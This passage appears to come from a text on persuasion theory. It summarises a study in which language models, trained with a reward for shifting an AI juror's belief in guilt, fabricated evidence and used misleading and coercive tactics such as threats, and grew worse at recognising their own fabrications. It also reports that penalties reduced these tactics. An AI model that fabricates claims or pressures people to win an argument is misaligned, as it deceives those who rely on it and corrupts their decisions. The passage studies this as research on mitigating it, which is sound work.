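Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used the same trials to train the prosecutor. The prosecutor, as sender, was a small language model (Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B) with a list of the evidence on record. It argued for conviction over three turns to a larger model playing a juror, which reported a probability of conviction after each turn. The training reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

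Against a juror who started at 0.1, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller sender and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The senders also invented more evidence, going from about one fabricated claim per game before training to more than six after 100 training steps. One of the cases was the trial of Francis Smith, who killed Thomas Millwood in 1804 during a scare about a ghost in Hammersmith. A sender told the juror that nobody had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing, a claim that was not in the evidence it had received.

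Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor could not have done this, because he has to report his results truthfully. Wei and colleagues told their senders to use the evidence on record, but nothing in the first round of training enforced that instruction. Their results show that the assumption of truthful reporting failed when the reward depended only on persuasion, but they do not affect the theorem about how much a truthful prosecutor can gain.

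The juror did not behave like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge either. If a rational juror's prior matches the true share of guilty defendants, her belief will not change on average, whatever the prosecutor does. If her prior is too low, learning the truth can raise her average belief, but fabricated claims give her no reason to raise it. A rational juror who knew how the sender had been trained would also have discounted its unsupported claims. The rise in the juror's average belief to 0.96 probably reflects her credulity at least as much as the sender's skill in choosing evidence. The model that played the juror also counted the fabrications, so the exact numbers depend on its judgement.

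The senders did not always realise that they were fabricating. Wei and colleagues showed them their own invented claims and asked whether they were true. The senders accepted more of these claims when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. Training made them more inclined to fabricate and worse at recognising a given set of fabrications.

Wei and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward each time the model used a misleading or coercive tactic. This works like the cost of lying in Kartik's model, but also covers tactics such as threats. After 200 steps, the penalty had cut the number of such tactics per game by more than half, but persuasion had improved by only about a quarter. Threats and other forms of pressure fell more than distortions of the evidence. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model gave better results on both counts.

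Teaching the senders to recognise fabrications had much less effect. They became almost perfect at spotting invented evidence, but without a penalty they used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before.
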